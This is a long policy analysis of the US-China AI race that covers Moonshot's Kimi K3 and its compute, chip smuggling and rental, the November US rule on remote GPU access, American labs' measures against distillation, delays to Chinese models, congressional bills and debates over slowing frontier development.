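If this run took between 10% and 23% of Moonshot's research compute, as final runs did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, then Moonshot's research compute would have cost roughly $250 million to $580 million in total. Anthropic spent between seven and 17 times as much on research compute in 2025. The estimate leaves out K3's reinforcement learning, and the number of tokens is a guess, but it suggests that K3 needed neither extraordinary efficiency nor an enormous secret data center.

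K3 is consistent with Epoch's argument, because Moonshot probably had several times less compute than the leaders and built a model about five months behind theirs. To contradict that argument, a lab would have to overtake the leaders with similarly little compute. Patel may still be right that skill made up for much of the difference in compute, but we can't measure how much without knowing what Moonshot gained from distillation and how many chips it had.

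Demand for K3 made the shortage easier to see. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of the launch because it had run out of capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the magazine that publishing a model's parameters lets it run on the chips of every company that hosts it. This can leave Moonshot with more of its own chips for research, but it also loses some customers who would have paid to use them.

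### The chips behind Kimi K3

Patel added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, which may partly explain K3. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in other countries were decisive for K3's development.

The American government makes a similar but more specific claim. Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, part of the Blackwell line that the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies. He said it had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes the post and reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. Kratsios did not say how many chips were involved, and "likely" leaves open whether Moonshot trained K3 on them.

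Documents that Bloomberg obtained in November describe another deal. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, another Blackwell model, in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner, which describes itself as a drone distributor.

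Even if the documents are genuine, they don't show how Moonshot trained K3, which had come out in July. The deal is also too small for pretraining K3. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, or 256 in all. If each chip did the work of 2.5 H100s, pretraining would take about five years by the estimate above. The servers would be much better suited to serving users. According to SemiAnalysis, cited by The Decoder, K3 doesn't fit on a standard server with the earlier B200 chips and needs something like the B300, which has more memory.

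The documents list a price of about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg puts at roughly 350% above the American rate. If other Chinese labs pay similar premiums for restricted chips, comparisons of spending understate the gap in computing power.

### Where the rest of China's chips come from

Chinese companies have bought most of their Nvidia chips legally. In 2024 Nvidia delivered about a million to China, mostly weakened versions that complied with the export rules, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The US government approved sales of the stronger H200 in late 2025, but the Chinese government reportedly urged some companies to pause their orders and use Chinese chips. Part of China's chip shortage may therefore be its government's choice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just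 over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that their share had been falling.

Smuggled chips would add a good deal to this. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites evidence from indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, its central estimate is 660,000, about a third of all China's computing power, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also suggest a large flow. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

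Much less is known about renting, because cloud companies don't publish how much computing power Chinese companies use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is roughly what American cloud companies have left after supplying American labs. It is far too high if ChinaTalk's total of 2.7 million, which includes rented chips, is even roughly right. Renting may still matter a great deal to an individual lab. In the fall of 2026, while Washington was moving to restrict renting, Moonshot was looking for capacity in Europe. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, it mainly wanted chips for serving users but also asked about clusters for training.

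Chinese-made chips are a smaller source of computing power, though labs can now use them for more of their work. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, a fifth as many chips as Nvidia delivered that year. Z.ai told Yicai that it now serves its models on about 100,000 Chinese chips and that its cost per token fell by 80% in the first half of 2026. If a lab can serve its customers on Huawei's chips, it can keep its Nvidia chips for research.

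### LongCat, and what it means to rely on American chips

Training on Chinese chips used to be rare. In June 2025, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* found that developers had used them for only two of the models it counted as developed entirely in China. A year later Meituan released LongCat 2.0, trained without any Nvidia hardware. Gul reports that by the end of June it was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. That shows people found LongCat useful for its price, but not that it was close to the frontier. Meituan's achievement also doesn't mean there are enough Chinese chips for every lab to do the same.

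Most other labs still depend on Nvidia, but unlike copying Claude or GPT, using Nvidia's chips doesn't give a lab any of an American model's abilities. American labs also rely on other companies' hardware. Anthropic rents most of its chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and warned in its filing that these companies, which also compete with it, could put their own needs first.

Anthropic can choose between American suppliers, while Washington can restrict all of a Chinese lab's American suppliers at once. Anyone asking whether Chinese labs could lead if the United States cut off everything it controls should therefore count chips as a form of dependence. Labs that rent chips face the greatest risk, because they can lose access to a chip in Thailand when the lease ends, whereas chips in their own data centers would keep working after a ban.

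### What Chinese scientists say

Lin Junyang (also known as Justin Lin), then at Qwen, said at a Tsinghua University summit in January 2026 that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). The lower end of that range agrees with Epoch's figures.

People usually credit Lin with the summit's best-known estimate, that a Chinese company has less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. eWeek instead attributes it to the speakers in general and adds that one of them called even 20% "highly optimistic". The estimate was offhand, but it matters because people who build Chinese models have little reason to understate their own prospects.

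Tang Jie said at the same summit that the gap "may in fact be widening". Epoch AI quotes a version of this remark to support its view that a growing difference in compute could widen the gap between the two countries' models. But Tang's stated reason was that American labs had many unreleased models. On Epoch's index, which covers released models, the average Chinese lag was about the same in the first eight months of 2026 as before. That doesn't refute Tang, since he was talking about models that outsiders can't test.

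In August, Tang told investors that adding parameters brings limited benefits when compute is scarce, so Z.ai spent a month on more reinforcement learning for GLM-5.3 without changing the base model. That decision paid off, but the shortage meant Z.ai couldn't make every improvement at once.

Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful. He thought a Chinese company could lead the world in AI in three to five years, because Chinese companies had come from behind in electric vehicles and other industries. He agreed that China needed better chips, but also said that its researchers were unwilling to take risks and define the next big approach.

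### What happens if AI does more of the research?

AI models are starting to speed up the work of building AI. Epoch AI wrote in April that the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The richest labs would then benefit both from having the best models and from having enough chips to run many copies of them. The gap in capability could grow even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

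How much a lead in compute matters depends on how much better the leaders' AI research assistants are. Suppose one lab has ten times as much compute as another. If AI doubles what both labs learn from each chip, the leader still learns ten times as much. If the leader has a stronger unreleased model that triples what it learns from each chip, while the follower's model doubles it, the leader learns 15 times as much.

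Chinese labs already have models that can do some of this work. K3's technical report, as described by Yicai, includes a test in which the model spent 24 hours speeding up four programs that carry out parts of a language model's calculations. It cut the time for one of them from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds and did about as well as Claude Fable 5 overall. Faster programs get more work out of each chip, so a lab with few chips has an especially good reason to use AI this way. It may gain less from using AI for research that needs large experiments, because a model's ideas have to wait for chips just as a person's do. As models take over more of skilled researchers' work, skill will become easier to get, and the number of chips a lab has will matter more.

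## What happened when access to American models and chips was tightened?

OpenAI and Anthropic began blocking distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. If answers from American models are the core of the Chinese labs' strategy, as the US agencies claim, labs that lose them should stall. Their models would improve little beyond the last American models they could distill, and a seven-month lag would grow to about 19 months in a year. If distillation mainly saves time and money, the lag should grow by a few months while the labs build substitutes, and then settle. By late November, Z.ai's next flagship model was late, and Moonshot had reportedly switched to distilling other models. That looks more like a delay than a stall, but three months is too short to rule out a stall.

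### How American companies made distillation harder

Zhou reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic has stopped users from editing the earlier part of a conversation with Claude. Such editing gives users more ways to make the model reveal reasoning it normally hides. Anthropic also strengthened the isolation between its older and newer models. Cornelißen, citing The Information, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic now give worse answers to suspicious requests or pass them to weaker models.

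A poor answer can harm a lab more than a refusal, because the lab may not notice it. For code and mathematics, the lab can filter out wrong answers automatically, but if the share of correct answers fell from 60% to 20%, it would have to collect three times as many answers to get the same amount of training data. Writing and open-ended research have no automatic test, so poor answers could end up in the training set.

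Chinese researchers also suspect that American models' answers now contain watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the choice of words. A model trained on the answers can pick up the pattern. If an American company found its watermark in a Chinese model's writing, that would be much better evidence than a log of requests, because it would show that the answers had reached the training data.

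Chinese labs can still use whatever they collected from American models before the safeguards improved. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic linked nearly 200 million Claude exchanges to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Blocking access should therefore hurt a lab most when it wants a skill that only the newest American models have.

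### What the sources said about GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

The main account of the effects is a Reuters report of November 26, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, a summary by Constantin (2026), adds details. All their sources are anonymous.

| Claim | Reuters' source | Status on November 26 |
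|---|---|---|
| Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and missed the date | Two people familiar with the matter | Had happened |
| Better safeguards against distillation were partly to blame | One of the two | One person's explanation |
| The new chip rule could push the release from year-end to the first quarter of 2027 or later | The same person | Forecast |
| Safeguards slowed Moonshot's work, and the latest Google and Meta models were attractive substitutes | One person familiar with Moonshot | One person's account |
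| Moonshot's interval between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more | People familiar with the matter | Forecast, if Moonshot loses all overseas compute |

Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters, and neither did Moonshot, Google or Meta.

GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, which would make it slightly larger than Kimi K3, which Moonshot called the world's largest open-weight model at launch, according to Daily Maverick's *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). The only delay so far is about a month, from November to the end of the year, and Reuters' source attributes only part of it to the safeguards. The delay into 2027 is a forecast, and the source attributes it to the chip rule.

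Z.ai could have been relying on American models in several ways. For GLM-5, it used them to separate difficult problems from faulty ones, and it may have planned to do so again. It may also have wanted example solutions for long tasks that its own models rarely finish. It could find a substitute for either use, but that would take time.

Kimi K4 was not yet late in November. Six months after K3's launch is January 2027, and a year after it is July. If K4 would have been five months behind the American frontier in January, it would be 11 months behind if Moonshot released it unchanged in July. But Moonshot could use the extra time to improve it, and another Chinese lab could do better in the meantime. Cornelißen reports that Moonshot also put an intermediate model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face in early November, so a longer wait for K4 doesn't mean a year without progress.

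If Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models, it still finds other models' answers valuable enough to seek new sources, which is evidence against the view that distillation hardly matters. But it would also mean that Moonshot still has access to strong American models, and it may lose little by switching, since the most capable model is often not the best teacher. Its experience so far therefore can't show what a complete cut-off would do. Even if Google and Meta also blocked distillation, Chinese labs could still download American open-weight models.

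### DeepSeek's estimate of a complete cut-off

In October, according to accounts of The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, DeepSeek's researchers estimated that the lag behind the best American models could grow to nine months, from three to six, if distillation became impossible. The News International describes this as DeepSeek's own lag, while Cornelißen describes it as the lag of Chinese models in general.

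DeepSeek gave the starting figure of three to six months in its paper on V4, but CAISI's tests put that model eight months behind. If DeepSeek understates its present lag, nine months is also too low. The difference between the starting figure and nine months, which is also three to six months, is more useful. Adding it to the average lag of about seven months on Epoch AI's index gives 10 to 13 months.

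That would be a serious setback for companies that compete by staying close to the leaders, but they would keep advancing, provided the lag stops growing once the labs have adjusted. The researchers know their own training data, and they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how much they owe to a practice their company has played down. Still, this is a second-hand report of an internal guess, and nobody outside DeepSeek can check how the researchers made it.

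### The November chip rule

While the American labs were blocking distillation, the US government moved to restrict chip rentals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), said its new rule should stop companies from getting around export controls by using American chips remotely in third countries. The rule took effect on November 19.

Under the rule summarized in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The same applies when the compute is for companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule goes by where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese lab can't avoid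 it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Most reports round this to 750 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. It applies to one data center or to several that share work over a network, so an operator can't get around it by splitting a large cluster between linked buildings.

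Under this limit, a Chinese lab could still run some useful experiments abroad without a license, but it couldn't train a flagship model there. Pretraining Kimi K3, at the earlier rough estimate of 28 million chip-hours, would take more than four years on 750 H100s. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning run, which took 101,000 chip-hours on similar chips, would take less than six days.

The rule applies to the companies that supply and operate the chips, so it affects Chinese labs only indirectly. Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", which means they could lose access to new American chips. The government could grant the licenses, and it is accepting comments on the rule until January 19.

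A separate part of the rule makes it harder to supply new data centers in countries where Chinese labs have rented data center capacity. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company that meets the rule's conditions. A week after the rule took effect, The News International reported that Nvidia had halted server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

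Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents chips abroad to train its models. It recently canceled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, The News International reports. The Business Times puts the rental price of the B300, a Blackwell chip, at $7.19 an hour, so $150 million would buy about 21 million chip-hours. If a B300 does the work of 2.5 H100s, those chip-hours are nearly twice what K3's pretraining would need, although Moonshot might also have used the chips to serve customers.

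The same B300 price was 7% higher at the end of October. Data centers in Asia have been approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. Both facts suggest that Chinese demand was already leaving the region before the 90 days ended, though rental prices also change for other reasons.

### How much of the delay comes from lost answers?

The chip rule alone is very unlikely to have made Z.ai miss its planned release date for GLM-5.5. The rule took effect near the end of the month planned for the release, and it gave existing arrangements another 90 days. But Z.ai or its suppliers may have expected the rule and changed their plans earlier, so a lack of chips could still have contributed.

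Large models are also often late for ordinary reasons. GLM-5.5 is about four times the size of the model behind GLM-5.4, and a training run on that scale can fail in ways smaller runs don't. Z.ai was already short of compute in August, and any chips and staff it used for GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 were unavailable for GLM-5.5.

Most articles on the delays repeat Reuters or The Information, so they add little independent evidence. The person who blamed the safeguards may also have had a motive. Z.ai has shareholders to reassure, and an insider there might rather blame American companies for a missed deadline than admit to a failed training run. But blaming the safeguards also means admitting that Z.ai relied on answers from American models, which is awkward because the US government accuses it of taking them.

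Losing chips also makes it harder to replace answers from American models, because a lab needs compute to get example solutions from its own model instead. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, collecting 5,000 examples takes about five million attempts, nearly as many as R1-Zero made in its whole training run. This would be extremely expensive for an agent that works on each attempt for an hour. Reinforcement learning needs few outside answers once it is under way, but a lab without spare compute may struggle to get that far on the hardest tasks. Some of the delay may therefore come from the combination of the two restrictions, in which case it can't be divided exactly between them.

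### GLM-5.4

On November 23, four days after the chip rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, for which it started from an existing 750-billion-parameter model. According to the company, GLM-5.4 performs as well as models three or four times its size because of a new design. If this is true, Z.ai has made a kind of progress that copying another model's answers doesn't provide.

The claim warrants caution. CAISI found GLM-5.2 considerably weaker at coding than Z.ai had said, so GLM-5.4 needs outside tests too. A model with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily need less computation, because some designs save memory by using the same parameters several times for each token. Z.ai is also building a model four times as large, so it evidently thinks size still matters with the new design.

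GLM-5.4 shows that Z.ai could still release a new model two months after the safeguards became stricter. It is weaker evidence that Z.ai can manage without answers from American models, since the company may have collected the training data before September.

### Observations that could separate the two effects

Z.ai and Moonshot offer the best comparison, because both face the same safeguards but depend on different chips. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data center, which runs on Chinese chips that the American rule doesn't cover. The comparison is imperfect, since Reuters' source expects the rule to delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 as well.

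| What to compare in 2027 | If lost answers matter more | If lost chips matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot and Z.ai | Both slow down by similar amounts | Moonshot slows down more |
| New large models and updates to old ones | Updates bring smaller gains, especially on long agent tasks | Large models arrive late, but updates keep bringing large gains |
| Before and after February 17 | Delays begin before the date and get worse if Google and Meta also block distillation | Delays grow after overseas data centers stop serving Chinese labs |
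| Service to customers | Little change | More waiting lists, usage limits or price rises |

Comparing start-ups with ByteDance or Alibaba would be less useful for separating the effects of losing American models from those of losing chips, because the larger companies should cope better with either restriction. If a lab recovered after getting more Chinese chips, the cause would also be unclear, because the lab could have used those chips to replace the answers it no longer got from American models.

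Such a recovery may take years. *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (AFP, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026) quotes experts who expected the restrictions to reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip industry.

It should be easier to establish whether Chinese labs have stalled than which restriction slowed them. An average lag of 10 to 13 months on Epoch AI's index in late 2027 would fit the DeepSeek researchers' estimate, though losing access to chips could cause the same lag. If the lag is close to 20 months and still growing, Chinese progress will have largely stopped. That would be strong evidence for the American position only if the labs still had enough chips to train large models.

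## How does the dispute change judgements of the US-China race?

Governments and companies have to act now on a forecast of how much Chinese labs need American models' answers, because they can't wait until late 2027 to find out. Their forecast depends on what they think holds Chinese labs back.

| What mainly limits Chinese labs | If American companies block distillation | What Washington should do first |
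|---|---|---|
| Access to American models' answers | Chinese progress slows sharply, and the American lead lasts | Block distillation and punish it |
| Computing power | Chinese labs lose a few months | Restrict chips, whether sold, smuggled or rented |
| Nothing for long, because the labs find substitutes | Chinese labs soon recover | Use the lead while it lasts, and compete on more than the best model |

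The table has no row for skill because Washington can do little to take it away. The more Chinese progress comes from skill, the less Washington would achieve by blocking Chinese labs from getting American models' answers. Most people in the debate recommend a mixture of these policies but disagree about which deserves the most effort.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, describes two possible futures. In one, Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls, disrupts distillation and speeds up the use of American AI. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so a major capability that appears in the United States that year doesn't reach China until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington does little. Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Chinese economy and army adopt them quickly, and China sells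 cheap AI to much of the world.

Anthropic's scenario in which Washington does little looks a lot like the present, since Chinese models already trail by about seven months on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic warns in its introduction of Chinese companies "even overtaking America", but they don't overtake it in the scenario. Anthropic mostly forecasts that the right policies could double or triple the lead, rather than that the lead will vanish without them.

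Anthropic credits Chinese labs with "world-class talent" and argues that a lack of compute holds them back. It says they have stayed close by smuggling chips or using them in foreign data centers, and by distilling American models. It doesn't estimate how many months the chips and the distillation have each taken off their lag. If the estimate attributed to DeepSeek's researchers is right, ending distillation would increase the average lag to between 10 and 13 months. That barely reaches the bottom of Anthropic's range, so most of a 24-month lead would have to come from chips.

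Anthropic's own priorities are consistent with this. Testifying to the Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In the May paper, Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

The ChinAI newsletter article *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects to Anthropic's deadline for powerful AI. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and the company now speaks of 2028. A delay of a year or two could leave the forecast roughly right but still matters, because a lead is most valuable when such AI arrives. If the date keeps moving, Washington has to keep Chinese labs short of chips for longer,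 and China has more time to build its own.

### Kyle Chan's testimony

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution put more weight on Chinese engineering when he testified on April 16 at a House committee hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan (2026) said that distillation campaigns "are serious and should be prevented" but don't fully explain Chinese progress. He argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognize genuine innovations in the Chinese labs' papers. He thought the labs had probably stayed close through a combination of efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power abroad and distillation, but he didn't rank these factors.

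Chan supports chip controls but considers them a partial solution, because they slow Chinese labs now while pushing China to make its own chips. Nvidia held at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese-made chips took 41% of it in 2025. Anthropic counters that Beijing launched its main chip programs years before the controls. Chan accepts that the effort is decades old, but thinks American restrictions made it far more urgent.

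The two sides' chip figures are compatible because they measure different things. If Nvidia's output of computing power tripled in 2027 while Huawei's fell from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's, Huawei's output would still grow by 50%. Chinese labs could then keep improving while falling further behind in compute. So Chan can be right that the controls won't stop Chinese progress even if they protect the American lead, as Anthropic argues.

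They differ more over how much that lead matters. Anthropic considers having the most capable model the most important part of the competition. Chan sees several contests, including efficiency, adoption and robotics, and says Beijing cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about building the most advanced AI. He would put most of the American effort into electricity supply, open-weight models and compute for university researchers. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American AI companies warn that they are running short of power. Chan's proposals would make sense whether or not Chinese labs depend on distillation.

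### "Caught up" and "falling behind"

Other analysts have changed their forecasts with the news. In June, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the chips and data to compete at the frontier at all. After Kimi K3 and a new Alibaba model came out in July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". By late November, news reports described delays at Z.ai and a possible long wait for Kimi K4.

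None of this news was a good basis for a long-term forecast. The lag is shortest just after a Chinese launch, and a missed release date can have ordinary causes. Ryan Fedasiuk, who declared in his report on K3 that China had caught up, was more cautious in Chow's article: "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on."

China can also catch up commercially without matching the best American model. In Deutsche Welle's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), technology specialist Alvin Graylin says that for 98% of customers a difference of 1% or 2% isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that the White House's April memorandum, NSTM-4, described a similar threat, in which copied models sell for less than the originals. If the main harm is lost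 sales, it could continue even if Chinese models lag by a year or more.

### What Washington has done about distillation

In NSTM-4, the White House promised to share information with American AI companies, help them build defenses and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. Companies have been slow to share information with one another because they are unsure how much antitrust law allows. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that a research group, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance.

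The threats grew after K3's launch in July. President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions for stealing intellectual property. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials were weighing limits on government purchases, security warnings and other pressure short of a ban. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would require American companies to get a license to export to them.

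A full ban would be hard to enforce because companies can download open-weight models and use them without dealing with the Chinese developer, as Uko (2026) points out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.

By November 20, the United States had still not punished any Chinese lab for distillation. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a milder plan to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage companies from using the models without angering industry or Beijing. Reuters couldn't establish whether the plan was gaining support. The government had not been consistent, since one of its own websites had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

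Two American measures announced on October 19 had grounds other than distillation, though they look like punishments for it. One was a Department of Homeland Security order that told 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says the reason was the risk of sending federal data to China, and reports no public sign that any agency was using DeepSeek. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates the order to late July.

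The other measure sanctioned five Chinese companies and investment entities linked to Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that Washington used a law against the theft of trade secrets. The law fitted the case well because Ding had taken thousands of pages of confidential documents. The legal position on distillation is less clear, as Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026) notes.

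The strongest American measure so far, the November rule on rented chips, restricts access to compute but not to American models' answers. American officials call distillation the core of the Chinese strategy, but one would expect this policy from a government that thought Chinese labs were limited more by chips. The choice may have more to do with legal powers, because the Commerce Department could already control chip exports.

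### The bills in Congress

The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in April. According to Just Security, the government would have 180 days to identify the companies that extract American models' capabilities and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. It would publish their names and vote on adding them to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their property, but wouldn't have to. Just Security's contributor argues that this discretion is useful because the president could offer not to freeze a lab's property if it stopped the extraction.

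The same contributor strongly favors sanctions but concedes that "the public record does not yet show how central" distillation is to any particular lab. The bill would also require an official assessment, which could supply some of that evidence if enough of the government's findings on each lab's methods became public.

Critics worry that the bill could punish the wrong people. The Taiwanese article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports objections that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. The proposed remedy is to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence against each listed company. Sanctions could also hurt American businesses that have built products on a listed lab's models.

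The bill had still not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A less forceful bipartisan bill would have the government write guidance on resisting distillation (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). Two House committee chairmen are also investigating American companies' use of Chinese models.

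### Beijing's threat of countermeasures

China's commerce ministry responded to the talk of sanctions in July by accusing Washington of "AI hegemony". It also promised to take all necessary measures to protect China's interests, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry repeated the promise in October, after the DeepSeek order and the sanctions over Google's secrets. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that it again credited Chinese companies' progress to long-term research. That responds to the charge of distillation, but neither measure was based on that charge.

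The ministry didn't say in either statement what it would do. The threat may still have had some effect, because officials said they preferred disclosure to new restrictions partly to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

### Can American labs afford to slow down?

The length of the lead also matters to people who want AI companies to move more carefully. In February 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that the argument against slowing down, that China would "just jump ahead and beat us", was "absolutely correct". By September 2026 he had nevertheless called on AI companies, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

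On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling this "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. But Anthropic's delay shortens the American lead by less than that if OpenAI or Google releases a better model in the meantime.

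A wider slowdown would erode the American lead more if Chinese labs rely less on American models. The frontier normally rises about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and Chinese models trail by about eight. If American labs worked at half speed for two years, they would gain 14 points instead of 28. Chinese labs that kept gaining 14 points a year without help would turn their eight-point deficit into a six-point lead. Labs that could learn only from American models' answers would draw level at best. Chinese labs probably fall between these two cases, because they do their own research but also benefit from seeing what American labs achieve. Officials who regard distillation as the core of China's strategy therefore have less reason to fear a slowdown than those who think Chinese labs can advance alone.

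In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) gives another reason to think the US can risk a slowdown. He argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than being a few months ahead. As AI takes over more research, compute can do the work of researchers, so a country that has slowed down can use it to speed up again. On this view, losing control of chips is much more dangerous than losing a few months.

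Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States can't. By estimates for the end of 2025, a single project with all of China's computing power would have had nearly 60% more than OpenAI. Pooling would be hard because the chips belong to competing companies, many are in use serving customers, and some are abroad. Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed during a slowdown.

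Ordinary safety rules matter much less than a deliberate slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of the proposed rules at perhaps 1% to 2%, which would reduce a tenfold US advantage in compute to about 9.8 times.

At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, longer than any plausible lead would allow. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. His group favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the offer of an agreement is serious, and resuming slowly if talks fail. Whether blocking distillation would extend the lead from seven months to ten or to 24 makes little difference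 to this plan.

Anthropic also wants to talk to China about safety, but thinks talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. It argues that in a close race, companies in both countries would cut back on testing and governments would hesitate to impose rules. A large lead would relieve that pressure on American companies, but it might make Beijing less willing to cooperate if Chinese leaders believed that Washington was using the lead to put China permanently behind. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to such an advantage, and notes that Amodei doesn't make clear which capabilities a country must lead in, or for how long.

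### Who gains from each claim

American labs would benefit if Washington accepted their account of distillation, because limits on Chinese models would protect them from much cheaper competitors. The labs can also use it to explain to investors why a rival can come close at a fraction of the cost, which matters to companies preparing to sell shares. But Anthropic has lost some business because of its position. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities, according to Chhabra.

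Chinese labs have the opposite interest. DeepSeek and Moonshot are also seeking to go public, and investors will probably pay more for a company that can invent than for one that depends on a competitor's answers. The *South China Morning Post*, which published Chow's article about the shrinking lead, has an interest too because Alibaba owns it, as the newspaper disclosed in the article.

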